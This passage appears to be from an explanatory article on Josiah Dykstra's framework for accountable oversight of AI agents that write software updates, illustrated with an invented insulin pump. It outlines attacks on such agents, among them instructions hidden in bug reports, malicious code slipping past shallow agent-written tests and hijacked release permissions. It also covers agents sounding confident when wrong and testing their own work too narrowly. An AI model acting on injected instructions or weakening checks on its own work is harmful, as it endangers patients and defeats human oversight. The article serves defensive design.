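The Dagstuhl group could assume that engineers would write most of the explanations they exchanged. Now an AI agent might write the pump's update, its tests and a summary of the results. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Josiah Dykstra argues that attackers can exploit what people don't understand about an agent's work.

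An attacker who couldn't break into the pump might try to influence the update instead. The attacker could hide instructions in a bug report so that the agent misunderstands its task. If the agent's tests are shallow, the attacker could contribute dangerous code that passes them. If the agent has permission to release updates, the attacker could try to take it over. The attacker could also send the human reviewers so many small, harmless-looking changes that they approve one without reading it properly.

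Companies have always relied on work that no single person fully understands. Dykstra points out that when people do the work, they can answer questions about it, face consequences for mistakes and say when they are unsure. An AI agent doesn't bear responsibility in this way, works faster than reviewers can follow, and often sounds just as confident when it is wrong.

### Six conditions for partial understanding

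Dykstra therefore doesn't ask anyone to understand the whole system. Partial understanding is acceptable if it is accountable, which requires six conditions. The examples in this table apply them to the invented pump:

| Condition | What the manufacturer might do |
|---|---|
| Bounded scope and explicit assumptions | State that the dosing tests assume a loss of at most 2% of readings |
| Inspectable evidence | Keep test results that an assessor can check without relying on the agent's summary |
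| Assigned responsibility | Name the person who accepts the remaining uncertainty |
| Visible residual unknowns | Record that nobody has tested the update during intense exercise |
| Actionability | Make sure that patients can switch to manual dosing and engineers can withdraw the update |
| Temporal maintenance | Review the evidence when a new sensor changes the radio connection |

The first condition would have been especially useful here. If the assumption about lost readings had been written down, someone could have compared it with the new loss rate. But the manufacturer would still have needed a hazard analysis to realise that lost readings were worth mentioning. The conditions describe how to record and use such knowledge, but finding the dangers requires other methods.

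### Five principles for the design

Dykstra derives five design principles from these conditions. The first is to limit what an agent may do, and to limit it further when there is less evidence that its work is sound. The pump manufacturer's agent might be free to look for security flaws but not to release an update that affects dosing. People have to set these limits in advance, because an agent that could change them wouldn't be bound by them.

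An agent should also leave evidence of what it did, and something independent of the agent should check it. If the agent wrote both the update and the tests, it might test only whether the pump rejects false readings. An older set of tests that the agent can't change might include one for how the pump handles a weak radio signal. Dykstra warns that a second AI model with the same instructions and data would be a poor check, since it could easily make the same mistake.

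Engineers should keep track of their assumptions and notice when these stop being true. Dykstra proposes two ways to test whether they do. Evidence linkage is whether people can trace each claim to evidence, assumptions and a responsible person. Invalidation latency is how long it takes to notice that a claim no longer has support. To measure it, an auditor could raise the loss rate in a test system to 10% and time how long it takes someone to question the claim that the pump bases its doses on recent readings.

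The fourth principle is to give people the view that suits their role, as the manufacturer did for the patient, the doctor and the assessor. This isn't always enough. Dykstra adds that people already have beliefs and habits, so an experienced engineer may dismiss a warning that contradicts a favourite theory.

Finally, people must be able to intervene in time to change the outcome, and they need a register of what remains unknown. An engineer who has only an "approve" button and the agent's summary can't provide real oversight. Dykstra calls such a person a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for a system without being able to control it. The unknowns in the register should affect decisions about the system. If nobody has tested the pump during intense exercise, the manufacturer might withhold the update from athletes until someone has.

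A register like this could also help an attacker, because it lists what the manufacturer hasn't tested. Dykstra accepts that full disclosure may be unsafe and that attackers may target the records, for example by altering logs. The threat model therefore needs to cover the register.

Dykstra acknowledges that independent review, limited permissions and control of changes are established practices, and presents the principles as extending them to work done by agents. The principles are more plausible because security engineers have experience with the older versions, but this overlap also makes it harder to tell how much the new framework would add.

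Nobody has yet tested the framework in practice. Dykstra calls it "a framework, not a completed method" and leaves open how to measure whether an organisation's understanding is accountable. Counting the claims with evidence attached wouldn't be enough, because a company could document 95 of 100 claims and leave out the five that matter most to patients. A better test would be to give two groups of engineers the same faulty pump update, ask only one group to follow the principles, and count how many in each group notice the lost readings before approving the update.
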